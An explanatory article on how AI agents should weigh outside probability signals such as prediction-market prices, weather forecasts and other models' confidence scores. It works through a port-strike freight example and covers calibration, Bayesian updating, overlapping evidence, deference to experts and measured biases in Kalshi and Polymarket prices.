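# How autonomous agents should weigh outside probability signals of uncertain reliability

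## What is an outside probability signal, and what makes one reliable?

An outside probability signal is a probability for some event that a decision-maker gets from a source other than its own reasoning, such as a forecast chance of rain or the betting odds on an election. The decision-makers here are AI agents, which are systems built on large language models. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as planning, calling tools, retrieving evidence and keeping a memory over many steps. An agent can fetch a market price or query another model in a single tool call, so outside probabilities are easy to get. The hard part is deciding how much each one should change the agent's own estimate.

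The running example is an agent that books freight for a shipping company. Dockworkers at the destination port may strike. Strikes followed 30% of comparable past disputes, a share known as the base rate. After reading the news, the agent estimates a 40% chance of a strike. The price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, implies 70%. A second AI model estimates 85%. Rerouting the cargo costs $100,000 and avoids a $200,000 loss if the strike happens.

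Staying on course costs the company, on average, the probability of a strike times $200,000, so rerouting is cheaper once that probability passes 50%. At the agent's own estimate of 40%, the expected loss is $80,000 and the cargo should stay on course. The expected loss rises to $140,000 at the market's 70% and $170,000 at the second model's 85%, and either would justify rerouting. The decision therefore depends on which probability the agent uses. The agent doesn't have to accept the market price outright to justify rerouting, since moving more than a third of the way from 40% to 70% is enough.

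The stakes determine the threshold. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a similar example. If getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella on a dry day, the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 25%. A 40% forecast is therefore high enough to justify taking the umbrella, though it falls below the threshold in the freight example.

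### Where the numbers come from

The simplest prediction market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. In *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) read its price as the market's probability, assuming that traders are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average winnings. If a contract on a strike trades at 70 cents, a trader who thinks the strike is 80% likely expects to gain ten cents by buying it, while one who thinks it is 60% likely expects to gain by selling. The main reason to take the price seriously is that traders can make money by spotting errors in it.

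An exchange can publish a probability without making its own forecast. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, traders' orders set the price, and the site displays the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. If those offers are $0.34 and $0.40, the site displays a probability of 37%, although there may be nobody willing to trade at $0.37.

The meaning of a prediction market's price depends on how traders bet. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) shows that if traders have logarithmic utility, under which each extra dollar matters less the richer they are, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. A trader with wealth y and belief q buys y(q − π)/(π(1 − π)) contracts at price π. If two traders have $1,000 each, and one believes 80% and the other 60%, then at a price of $0.70 the first wants to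 buy about 476 contracts and the second wants to sell the same number, so the market clears at the average of their beliefs. If the more optimistic trader has $2,000 instead, the clearing price rises to about $0.73.

The economist Charles Manski objected that other assumptions break this link. Suppose traders are risk neutral, have equal budgets and stake all of their money. A price of $0.70 then shows only that 70% of them think the probability is above 70% and the rest think it is lower. Their average belief could be anywhere from 49% to 91%, a range that begins just under the freight threshold. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that this is an extreme case. With ordinary risk aversion and moderately spread beliefs, they find that the price is usually within about a percentage point of the average belief, with larger gaps near 0 and 1.

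Hedging can also push a contract's price above the probability of the event. For example, an importer who would lose heavily in a port strike may pay more for a contract that pays out if the strike happens than it is worth on average, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

Many published forecasts combine human judgment with statistical models. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) describe meteorologists who started from computer guidance and rarely changed it for forecasts more than six days ahead. For nearer days, they edited the verbal forecast, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the underlying numbers to fit, so the published percentage depended partly on how that program worked.

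A statistical model's closest equivalent to a reward is the error measure that its developers minimised on past data. Human forecasters on public platforms compete for scores and rankings. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened (*Scores FAQ*). This rule is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the rule then used by another platform, Good Judgment Open, was not proper. They also showed that tournaments with prizes for the top few places reward people for distorting their probabilities.

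Even a proper scoring rule can skew which forecasters answer a question. Suppose a platform ranks people by their average squared error, and a good forecaster's average is 0.16. Sempere and Lawsen's result implies that answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80% worsens her expected average, even if she knows that probability exactly. The port strike probably falls in that range, so the best forecasters on that platform would have a reason to skip it.

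An AI model's confidence score is usually the probability that its answer is correct. For a yes-or-no question about a future event, that amounts to a probability for the event. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 ways of getting a confidence score. Four ask the model to state its confidence, ten compute it from the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer, and thirteen measure how well repeated answers agree. Sixteen need access to the model's internals, which an agent querying a commercial model often lacks.

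A model's confidence score depends heavily on how it is obtained. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer from five open models fixed and recomputed its word-level probability after different preceding text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Stated confidence can also be unreliable. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models of three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right.

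The way these models are trained explains some of this. Pretraining rewards accurate probabilities, but only for the next word in a text. Later training typically rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Neither stage directly rewards a model for being right 85% of the time when it gives a probability of 85%, unless its developers add such a reward.

### Calibration, the Brier score and log-odds

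A source is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of p happen a fraction p of the time. If it gives 100 events a 60% probability, about 60 should occur. If only 45 do, the source is overestimating at that level. A single event can't show whether a source is calibrated. The market's 70% could have come from a calibrated source whether or not the dockworkers strike.

Calibration alone is a weak test of expertise, because a source can pass it by always giving the base rate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster who gives a 0.3 chance of rain every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) cites a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

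The Brier score is a better test. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the strike happens, the market's 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the agent's 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't, they score 0.49 and 0.16. A constant 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

To see how this separates useful from useless sources, suppose 100 port disputes lead to 30 strikes. An informed source identifies 20 of the disputes as risky, and 14 of those end in strikes. The other 80 produce the remaining 16. The last column gives the agent's total cost if it faces the freight decision in every dispute and reroutes whenever the source's probability is above 50%.

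| Source | Forecasts | Brier score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 30% for all 100 | 0.21 | $6.0 million |
| Informed, calibrated | 70% for 20, 20% for 80 | 0.17 | $5.2 million |
| Informed, miscalibrated | 45% for the same 20, 5% for 80 | 0.20 | $6.0 million |
| Perfect | 100% for 30, 0% for 70 | 0 | $3.0 million |

The base-rate source is perfectly calibrated but never changes what the agent does. The miscalibrated source is no better if the agent uses its numbers unadjusted, since even 45% is below the threshold. Yet it separates the disputes exactly as well as the calibrated one does. Foster and Hart split the Brier score into two parts. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases that got the same forecast, and the calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the actual frequency. The miscalibrated source has a refinement score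 of 0.17 and a calibration score of 0.03. An agent with enough past data could read 45% as 70% and 5% as 20%, which would remove the 0.03 and reduce the cost to $5.2 million. Relabelling can't improve the base-rate source, because it gives every dispute the same forecast.

The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% becomes 0, the base rate of 30% becomes −0.85, the agent's 40% becomes −0.41, the market's 70% becomes +0.85 and the second model's 85% becomes +1.73. Log-odds are useful because independent pieces of evidence can be added together. Suppose the agent learns that the union has booked picket marshals, which is twice as likely before a strike as otherwise. This adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the agent's log-odds, whatever its starting probability. It raises 40% to 57%, and 70% to 82%. It raises 98% only to 99%, so a change of one percentage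 point near certainty represents much more evidence than the same change near 50%. The calibration slope, which measures a source's overconfidence or underconfidence as a single number, also uses this scale.

### Five ways a signal can fail

A signal may be **miscalibrated**. Bickel and Kim found that when The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. They traced the problem partly to the editing tool, which seemed to treat all probabilities below about 30% as equally "dry". The forecasts for eight and nine days ahead, which humans rarely adjusted, had larger squared errors than simply forecasting the base rate would have had. A long enough record exposes miscalibration. The remaining failures are harder to detect from a record, since a source with an excellent one can still supply a bad number on a particular day.

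A signal may be **stale**. Polymarket shows the last traded price instead of the midpoint when the gap between the best bid and ask exceeds ten cents. The 70% for the strike could then be a single trade from before the latest round of talks, while the best bid and ask are now 35 and 55 cents. Crowd forecasts can also go stale, though more slowly. Sempere and Lawsen note that people who copy the crowd average to collect points rarely come back to update, and their old entries keep the average from moving when news arrives.

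The signal may give the probability of **a slightly different event**. In 2003 traders could buy a contract on whether John Poindexter, an official at the US defence research agency DARPA, would be out of the job by the end of August. Wolfers and Zitzewitz recount that the price jumped to around 80 on reports that he would soon resign, then drifted back toward 50 as August wore on, because the reports had left the date open. Anyone who read the price as the chance that he would resign at some point would have misread it. The strike contract could have the same problem. If it pays out on a strike at any port along the coast, and only half of such strikes would close the terminal that matters, then a 70% chance of a payout means only a 35% chance that the terminal closes, and rerouting the cargo is no longer worthwhile. The settlement rules are therefore as much a part of the signal as the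 price. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) adds that a market can function only if some trusted mechanism turns what happened into an unambiguous result.

The signal may be **a copy** of something the agent has already counted. If the second model looked up the market price before giving its 85%, the two numbers are not two independent reasons to expect a strike. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) calculated how much language models' forecasts could lower the Brier score of a forecast already available from a market, crowd or statistical model. Showing the models that existing forecast first cut the improvement by more than half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. A signal can even be a copy of the agent's own view. In a trading experiment in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), one AI trader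 put an event at 75% and saw the price reach 1.00. It wrote that the other traders might have favourable private information or might be overreacting to its own large early purchase, but it could not determine which from the price alone.

Finally, someone may have **manipulated** the signal, changing it on purpose for a reason other than accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen cite a dubious 2017 poll that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. After it appeared, the price of a Stabenow win on the PredictIt exchange fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing the day at 70. One political scientist who looked into the poll thought its makers mainly wanted to troll the press and that moving the market was a secondary aim, but their motive would have made no difference to an agent reading the price that afternoon.

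## How should one outside probability change an agent's own estimate?

In Bayesian decision theory, an outside probability is a piece of evidence, like the news about the picket marshals. The agent has to compare how often the market would show 70% before a strike with how often it would show 70% before a peaceful settlement. If the two frequencies are equal, the price gives no information about whether workers will strike.

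In *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, Morris (1974) described a method in which the decision-maker first writes down what she believes about the expert, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the expert's opinion with her own. Morris presented it as the first theory of using experts that fits the Bayesian view of probability throughout. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* calls this approach "supra Bayesian". By 1986 there were enough competing methods for Genest and Zidek to publish a taxonomy and annotated bibliography of them in *Combining Probability Distributions*.

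For an event A and a report q, Bayes' rule says:

new odds of A = old odds of A × P(q | A) / P(q | not A)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which depends on how the source behaves and only indirectly on the number it states. In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) imagine a meteorologist who gives a 60% chance of rain before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. Anyone who knows this habit should be certain of rain on hearing 60%, because she never says it before a dry day.

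### Sources that name an answer

The likelihood ratio is easiest to work out for a source that picks one of K possible answers. Suppose it is right with probability r, and when it is wrong it is equally likely to name any of the other K − 1 answers. If the named answer is true, the chance of hearing it was r. If some other answer is true, the chance was (1 − r)/(K − 1). Dividing r by that second quantity and taking the logarithm gives the amount to add to the named answer's log-odds:

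shift = ln(r/(1 − r)) + ln(K − 1)

With four answers and a source that is right 70% of the time, the log-odds of the named answer shift by 0.85 + 1.10 = 1.95, which multiplies the odds by seven. If the agent gave that answer a probability of 25%, it rises to 70%. If the source is right only 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, the two terms cancel and the estimate doesn't change. At 10% accuracy the shift is −1.10 and the named answer falls from 25% to 10%, because a source that does worse than chance is evidence against whatever it names. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation as its benchmark for language models, but the models tested moved toward the named answer even when the source's declared accuracy was zero.

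How much a source's answer should change an agent's estimate depends heavily on the number of possible answers. A source that is right half the time is useless on a yes-or-no question, but if there are 101 possible answers, it multiplies the odds of the one it names by 100. A source that knew nothing would rarely name that answer.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) derives the same formula and points out that the shift does not include the agent's own opinion. That opinion is already in the starting odds, so an agent that gives a report extra weight because it already found the answer plausible is counting its own opinion twice.

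In practice the agent will be unsure of r. For a single report, only the average value of r matters, as long as the source's quality has nothing to do with which answer is true. Suppose a source is equally likely to be a good one, right 90% of the time, or one that guesses at random among four answers. The average is 57.5%, so a report raises the odds of the named answer about fourfold. If the agent gave that answer a 1% probability, it should now give it about 4%. It should also trust the source much less, because a good source would seldom name such an unlikely answer. The probability that this source is good falls from 50% to about 14%, so its next report deserves less weight.

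Real sources also make some mistakes more often than others. The second term of the formula then becomes −ln ν, where ν is the share of the source's errors that land on the named answer when a particular rival is true. Suppose the four-answer source that is right 70% of the time names A. If 90% of its errors when B is true are A, the report multiplies the odds of A against B by only 2.6. If only 5% are A, it multiplies them by 47. Kawada and Kellis use the example of a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. An agent that calculated 127 itself should consider how often this calculator is off by exactly ten.

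A source may recognise one outcome of a yes-or-no question better than the other. Lindley and colleagues mention that doctors find appendicitis easier to diagnose than other causes of abdominal pain. Suppose a labour-news service warns before 90% of strikes but also before 60% of peaceful settlements. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises the agent's estimate of a strike from 40% to 50%. Its silence is more informative, because the service stays silent before only 10% of strikes but 40% of settlements. Silence therefore lowers the estimate from 40% to 14%.

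### Correcting a stated probability

The market and the second model give probabilities instead of answers, and the agent may need to translate those before using them, as with the miscalibrated source whose 45% meant 70%. Lindley and colleagues give the case of a meteorologist whose "2/3 actually means 1/2". A common way to write such a translation for the whole range of forecasts is:

corrected log-odds = a + b × reported log-odds

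The number b is the calibration slope. If b is 1 and a is 0, the source needs no correction. If b is below 1, the source is overconfident, and the correction pulls its forecasts toward the middle. If the second model has a slope of 0.5 and an a of 0, its 85% has log-odds of 1.73, which become 0.87, or 70%. Its 15% would become 30%. If the slope is above 1, the source is underconfident, and its forecasts should be more extreme. At a slope of 0, every report translates to the same number, so the source is worthless. If the slope is negative, the event is less likely when the source's forecast is higher. The number a corrects a constant bias toward one outcome. If a source doubles the odds of a strike in every dispute, a is −0.69, and its 70% becomes 54%. An agent would estimate both numbers from the source's past forecasts.

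Lindley and colleagues derive such a line by assuming that a source's reported log-odds follow one bell curve when the event is going to happen and another, with the same variance v, when it isn't. If the curves have means of μ and −μ, Bayes' rule gives the line above, where the slope is 2μ/v and a is the decision-maker's own log-odds before hearing the report. The slope is large when the source separates the two kinds of case well and small when its reports are scattered.

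In the worked example, μ is 1 and the variance v is 1.25, of which 1 comes from the expert's limited judgment and 0.25 from the expert's difficulty in putting a number on a belief. The slope is therefore 1.6. A decision-maker who starts at 50% should go to 75% on hearing 67%, and to 92% on hearing 82%. The decision-maker ends up more confident than the expert because a report as high as 82% is far more likely to have come from the curve for events that happen. With the same means and a variance of 4, the slope would be 0.5 and the decision-maker should end up less confident than the expert.

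The straight-line relationship depends on the assumption of bell curves, which real sources can violate. An editing tool that lumps low probabilities together, as The Weather Channel's seemed to, bends the line, so no single slope can correct for it.

### How much the evidence overlaps

Even a perfectly calibrated 70% isn't automatically the agent's new estimate, because the agent has evidence of its own. In the freight example both the agent and the traders can start from the 30% base rate. The agent's reading of the news took it from 30% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by 1.56. Whatever the traders know took the price from 30% to 70%, which multiplies the odds by 5.44. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, both factors apply to the base-rate odds of 3/7. The result is odds of 3.63, or 78%. In log-odds the calculation is:

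−0.41 (agent) + 0.85 (market) − (−0.85) (base rate) = 1.29

The combined estimate is higher than either original estimate because the agent's news and the traders' evidence both raised the probability from the same base rate. Both estimates include that base rate, so it must be removed once to avoid counting it twice.

"Independent" here means that the agent's evidence doesn't help predict what the traders know, either among disputes that end in a strike or among those that don't. The agent's evidence and the traders' knowledge can still agree more often than chance, because both help predict whether there will be a strike.

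Now suppose that the traders have read everything the agent has read, and more. The price already includes the factor of 1.56, and applying it again would count it twice, so the agent should move to 70%. But if the 70% predates the latest round of talks, and the agent has seen everything the traders had seen by then plus the news since, the price adds no information and the agent should stay at 40%.

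The table sets these cases beside an overconfident market with a slope of 0.5, whose 70% really means 60%.

| Evidence behind the price | New estimate, calibrated market | New estimate, overconfident market |
|---|---|---|
| Only things the agent already knows | 40% | 40% |
| Everything the agent knows, and more | 70% | 60% |
| Independent of what the agent knows | 78% | 70% |

In this example, overlap between the market's evidence and the agent's matters as much as the market's accuracy. Halving the slope lowers the estimate by eight to ten points, and so does replacing a market that has independent evidence with one that already has the agent's evidence. The agent ends up at 70% with either an overconfident market that has independent evidence or a calibrated market that already has the agent's evidence. A market that adds no new information makes the largest difference, and it is the only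 case in the table that changes the freight decision. Partial overlap gives estimates in between. If the traders have half of the agent's evidence, measured in log-odds, the calibrated market should move the agent's estimate to 74%.

Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that with one calibrated expert and a continuous quantity, the decision-maker should multiply the expert's probabilities by her own and rescale them to sum to one. For the strike, this gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 against, which rescales to a 61% chance of a strike. That is too low if the evidence is independent, because both estimates include the 30% base rate and multiplying them counts it twice. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects more generally that Morris's rule gives the decision-maker no way to express how her assessment and the expert's depend on each other.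 Calibrating the expert properly requires the same hard judgment that the rule was supposed to avoid. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also finds that the combined result is quite sensitive to dependence between sources.

An agent can also double count a single source by consulting it twice. Suppose it has moved to 78% by assuming the evidence was independent, then fetches the same 70% an hour later and treats it as new. It would multiply the odds by 5.44 again and arrive at 95% without any new information. An agent that remembers its conclusions but not the reasons for them could easily make this mistake.

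The agent has no formula for judging overlap, but it often has clues. If its 40% came from a wire story published well before the last trade, active traders have probably seen the story, and the agent's new estimate should be close to 70%. If the 40% came from the shipping company's own staff at the port, the traders probably haven't seen that information, and an estimate closer to 78% makes sense.

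### When should an agent simply defer?

Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking when one should adopt somebody else's probability outright. Under Bas van Fraassen's 1984 reflection principle, a person's confidence in a claim should be 70% on the supposition that they will be 70% confident of it tomorrow. Haim Gaifman wrote a parallel principle for experts in 1988. Adam Elga gives the example of a local weather forecaster in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Given that the forecaster's probability for rain is 60%, Elga's own is also 60%.

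Deferring in this way is compatible with the Bayesian calculation if the agent holds a particular belief about the source. To move from 40% to exactly 70%, the agent must think the market is 3.5 times as likely to show 70% before a strike as before a settlement, as in the middle row of the table. Equivalently, it must think that when it has the evidence it has now and the market shows 70%, a strike follows 70% of the time.

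One objection to full deference is that the listener may know something the expert doesn't. A forecaster who hasn't heard that someone is seeding the clouds will give too low a chance of rain. Elga calls an advisor a "guru" if the listener should believe what the advisor would believe after learning the listener's extra evidence. In the freight example, the traders would raise their estimate from 70% to 78% if they learned the agent's independent news, so the guru rule gives the same result as the calculation.

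Elga also argues that an advisor who is one's equal deserves the same weight as oneself. Averaging the two estimates, which gives 55% for the strike, treats the two sides equally, but so does the calculation that gives 78%. That calculation counts each side's evidence in full, while averaging counts it at half strength. Averaging makes sense if the two estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence, and much less sense if they come from different evidence.

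Experts who doubt themselves cause a more technical problem. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert "modest" if she isn't certain that hers are the opinions to defer to. If she is 70% sure that they are, a listener who supposes that they are must be 100% sure of it, but copying her would leave him at 70%, so strict reflection is impossible with a modest expert. In 1994, Ned Hall and others proposed a repair, now called New Reflection, in which the listener adopts the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert.

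Dorst and colleagues argue that New Reflection is too weak. In their counterexample there are two possibilities, and whichever one is true, the expert gives it a probability of only 20%. A listener who gives each possibility 50% can still satisfy New Reflection. But if he let this expert choose between two even-money bets of $1, one on each possibility, he would lose $1 every time. If he chose for himself, he would break even on average.

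Their alternative is to defer to an expert when, for any decision, one would rather act on her probabilities than on one's own. They call this Value and prove it equivalent to a condition on beliefs called Total Trust. Total Trust requires that if one learns that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t, one's own estimate should then be at least t. Value is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be more accurate than one's own by every reasonable measure of accuracy. They show that expecting her to have a better Brier score alone guarantees neither Total Trust nor even New Reflection.

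The principle is useful for outside signals because it can be limited to one subject, such as whether a strike will happen. Limited in this way, it lets an agent trust an expert without copying her numbers, even if she has no self-doubt. For example, the meteorologist says only 60% or 40%. A listener who starts at 50% should prefer her numbers to his own for any decision about rain. If the threshold for acting is between 40% and 60%, her number leads to the right choice every time, and at any other threshold it leads to the same choice as his 50%. He would do better still by reading her 60% as certainty. Likewise, an agent that prefers a market's price to its own estimate still has reason to adjust that price if it knows something about the market's errors or has news that the traders lack.

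### Can looking at a signal do harm?

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian never expects to do worse by looking at free information before a decision. After each possible report, the agent keeps the option it preferred before looking unless another option now has higher expected utility by its own estimate. Averaged over all possible reports, looking therefore can't lower the agent's expected utility, and raises it if at least one possible report would lead to a better choice.

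Suppose the agent's estimate is 40% and it hasn't yet seen the price. It believes the price is equally likely to be 70% or 10%, and that either would be the correct probability. At 70% the agent would reroute for $100,000, and at 10% it would stay on course at an expected cost of $20,000. The average cost is $60,000, compared with $80,000 if the agent doesn't see the price, so seeing it is worth $20,000. If the price could only be 45% or 35%, the agent would stay on course either way, and seeing the price would be worth nothing.

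Good's theorem assumes that getting the information requires no money, time or other resources, and that it doesn't change the event or the payoffs. This assumption fails if asking a freight broker for the odds of a strike prompts the broker to raise the price of rerouting. The standard proof also assumes that the agent knows exactly what it has learned and updates on it by Bayes' rule, though Dorst and colleagues work out when the guarantee still holds for an agent with some self-doubt. Kawada and Kellis use Good's theorem as their standard of rationality for language models, and find that the same outside evidence can help weaker models and harm stronger ones.

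The guarantee also covers only what the agent expects, given its beliefs about the source. Suppose the price is 70% or 10% with equal chance, as before, but strikes happen 45% of the time after a price of 70% and 35% of the time after a price of 10%. An agent that knows this will stay on course whatever the price and pay $80,000 on average. An agent that takes the prices at face value will reroute half the time and pay $85,000 on average. It expected to save $20,000 by looking at the price, but it lost $5,000 on average.

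## How accurate are prediction-market prices?

On average, prediction-market prices are close to the right probability. *The knowability of the future*, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, compares forecasts with outcomes for about a million resolved contracts and questions on four platforms. Events with a forecast probability of p% occurred about p% of the time. Prices are less accurate for some subjects. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *A Study from Tel Aviv University*, reports that they were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

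### Why a price can differ from a probability

Fees stop traders from correcting small pricing errors. Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, charges traders who accept an offer 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. At 70 cents, the fee is about 1.5 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 71% likely would expect to lose money by buying, and one who thinks it is 69% likely would expect to lose money by selling. The price can therefore stay at 70 cents while the right probability is anywhere from about 68.5% to 71.5%.

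The gap between buying and selling prices adds to this. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives the example of a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, "yes" cost 32 cents and "no" cost 72 cents, so buying both cost $1.04 for a guaranteed payout of $1. Kalshi displayed 28%, the price of the last trade, while Polymarket's midpoint rule would have given 30% for the same offers. Only $33.60 worth of "yes" contracts was available at 32 cents, and buying them all would have raised the best offer to 33 cents.

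Prices can also be off because traders have to wait for their money. Suppose a contract settles in a year, the exchange pays no interest, and traders could earn 5% elsewhere. A trader who knows the event has a 95% chance would pay at most 90.5 cents for "yes" and at most 4.8 cents for "no". If "yes" trades at 92 cents and "no" at 8, they have no reason to buy either, so the price can stay three points too low. Bürgi and colleagues cite work by Page and Clemen, who used this effect to explain why favourites on InTrade were underpriced long before settlement but not close to it.

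Traders' attitudes to risk also affect whether the price matches their average belief. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by He and Treich that, within a standard family of utility functions, the two match only when utility is logarithmic. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found, however, that the gap is usually small.

The largest gaps between a market's price and the probability an agent needs can come from the settlement rules. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* describes two contracts that followed a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship. Polymarket's pays if the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a hantavirus pandemic this year, and stood at 5%. Kalshi's pays if the WHO declares a public-health emergency of international concern, and stood at 7%. A shipping agent would want to know the chance that the virus spreads in a particular port, which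 neither price gives.

To get from the contract to its own question, the agent needs two more probabilities:

P(event) = P(contract pays) × P(event | contract pays) + P(contract doesn't pay) × P(event | contract doesn't pay)

Suppose the strike contract pays if the union calls a strike by June 30. The agent thinks 80% of such strikes would close its terminal. It also thinks there is a 10% chance of closure if the contract doesn't pay, because the employers might lock the workers out or the strike might start in July. A price of 70 cents then means a 59% chance of closure (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1). Rerouting is worthwhile only if the price is above 57 cents, and even a price of 95 cents means a 76.5% chance of closure. The formula uses the probability that the contract pays, so if the price needs correcting, the agent should do that first.

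### Overpriced long shots and underpriced favourites

Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from 2021 to April 2025 for 46,282 Kalshi contracts, counting both the "yes" and the "no" side. They used the last price of the day for up to eleven days before each market closed. Buyers of contracts costing less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. This pattern is called the favourite–longshot bias.

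A 60% loss on a five-cent contract means that the event happens about 2% of the time instead of 5%, a smaller forecasting error than the loss suggests. Buying "no" on the same contract costs 95 cents and wins about 98% of the time, a return of roughly 3%, so traders have little incentive to correct the price. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

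Traders' preference for betting on "yes" may contribute to overpricing. Edelstein (2026) reports a study by Bartlett and O'Hara of Kalshi markets on whether a specific person or company will do something. Traders bought "yes" about 61% of the time, and "yes" won about 32% of the time. These percentages don't prove overpricing by themselves, because a contract that wins 32% of the time would be underpriced at 25 cents.

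*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis, finds the same bias in 188,509 Polymarket markets. The overall calibration slope is 1.112, so prices should be slightly further from 50% than they are. The bias appears in every subject and grows with the time left until settlement.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) is the most detailed study, covering 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le sorted the Kalshi trades by subject, time to settlement and size, and estimated a calibration slope for each of the 216 combinations. A slope above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%. Political prices had this bias at almost every horizon. Their slope was 1.83 between two days and a week before settlement, which turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83%. Sports prices were nearly right within two days of settlement but had a slope of 1.74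 more than a month out. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, with slopes from 0.69 to 0.97. Le suggests that traders overreact to weather forecasts.

The slope varied with trade size only in political markets. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single-contract trades, so a large political bet doesn't indicate a more accurate price. The difference was smaller on Polymarket, and could have been due to chance once Le allowed for correlation between trades in the same market.

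Overpriced long shots and political prices that are too close to 50% are examples of the same distortion. If a contract costs 5 cents and the event has a 3% chance, the price is too close to 50%. The opposite contract's price of 95 cents is also too close to 50%, since that outcome has a 97% chance.

The studies disagree about how large the distortion is in politics. Bürgi and colleagues' estimate for political contracts would leave a 70-cent price at 70%, and it is too imprecise to distinguish from no favourite–longshot tilt. The results differ partly because the studies weight their data differently. Bürgi and colleagues count each contract once a day, while Le weights each trade by its number of contracts to get a slope of 1.83. When Le weighted all trades equally, the slope fell by 0.54, to about 1.29, which turns 70 cents into 75%. The samples also differ. Two-thirds of Bürgi and colleagues'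 prices are at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, while Le drops everything outside 5 to 95 cents.

Luck in a few elections may explain some of the rest. Contracts on individual states in presidential elections had some of the highest slopes in Le's political data, between 1.53 and 2.87. Grigera Naón (2026) notes in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that the market favourite won every state in 2024. When every favourite wins, any price short of certainty looks too cautious in hindsight. State results also tend to move together, so fifty correct predictions are much weaker evidence than fifty independent ones. Le finds that political prices are still too cautious after allowing for related trades, but also that about half of the variation in the slopes is noise.

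### Correcting a price of 5%, 70% or 95%

The table applies each study's estimates to three prices. It uses the fitted straight line from Bürgi and colleagues, but only the slope from each of the other two studies. Using only the slope assumes no constant bias toward "yes" or "no".

| Study and market | 5 cents | 70 cents | 95 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bürgi and colleagues, all Kalshi contracts | 3.4% | 71% | 96.5% |
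| Bürgi and colleagues, politics only | 3.2% | 70% | 95.2% |
| *The Price is (Almost) Right*, all of Polymarket | 3.6% | 72% | 96.4% |
| Le, Kalshi politics, two days to a week before settlement | 0.5% | 83% | 99.5% |
| Le, the same with every trade weighted equally | 2.2% | 75% | 97.8% |
| Le, Kalshi weather, three to six hours before settlement | 10% | 65% | 90% |

Outside politics and short-range weather, the corrections are small. A 5-cent price should usually be read as a 3% or 4% probability, a 70-cent price as 71% or 72%, and a 95-cent price as about 96%. For a political contract priced at 70 cents, 75% is a safer estimate than 83%, because the higher figure depends heavily on large trades.

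The largest corrections are also risky when prices are near 0 or 1. On the eve of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning, but David Crowley won. Applying Le's slope for political prices 12 to 24 hours before settlement would have raised Hong's chance to 98.7%, lowering her implied chance of losing from one in twenty to about one in eighty. One upset can't show which estimate was right, but an agent that had bet more because of the higher one would have lost more.

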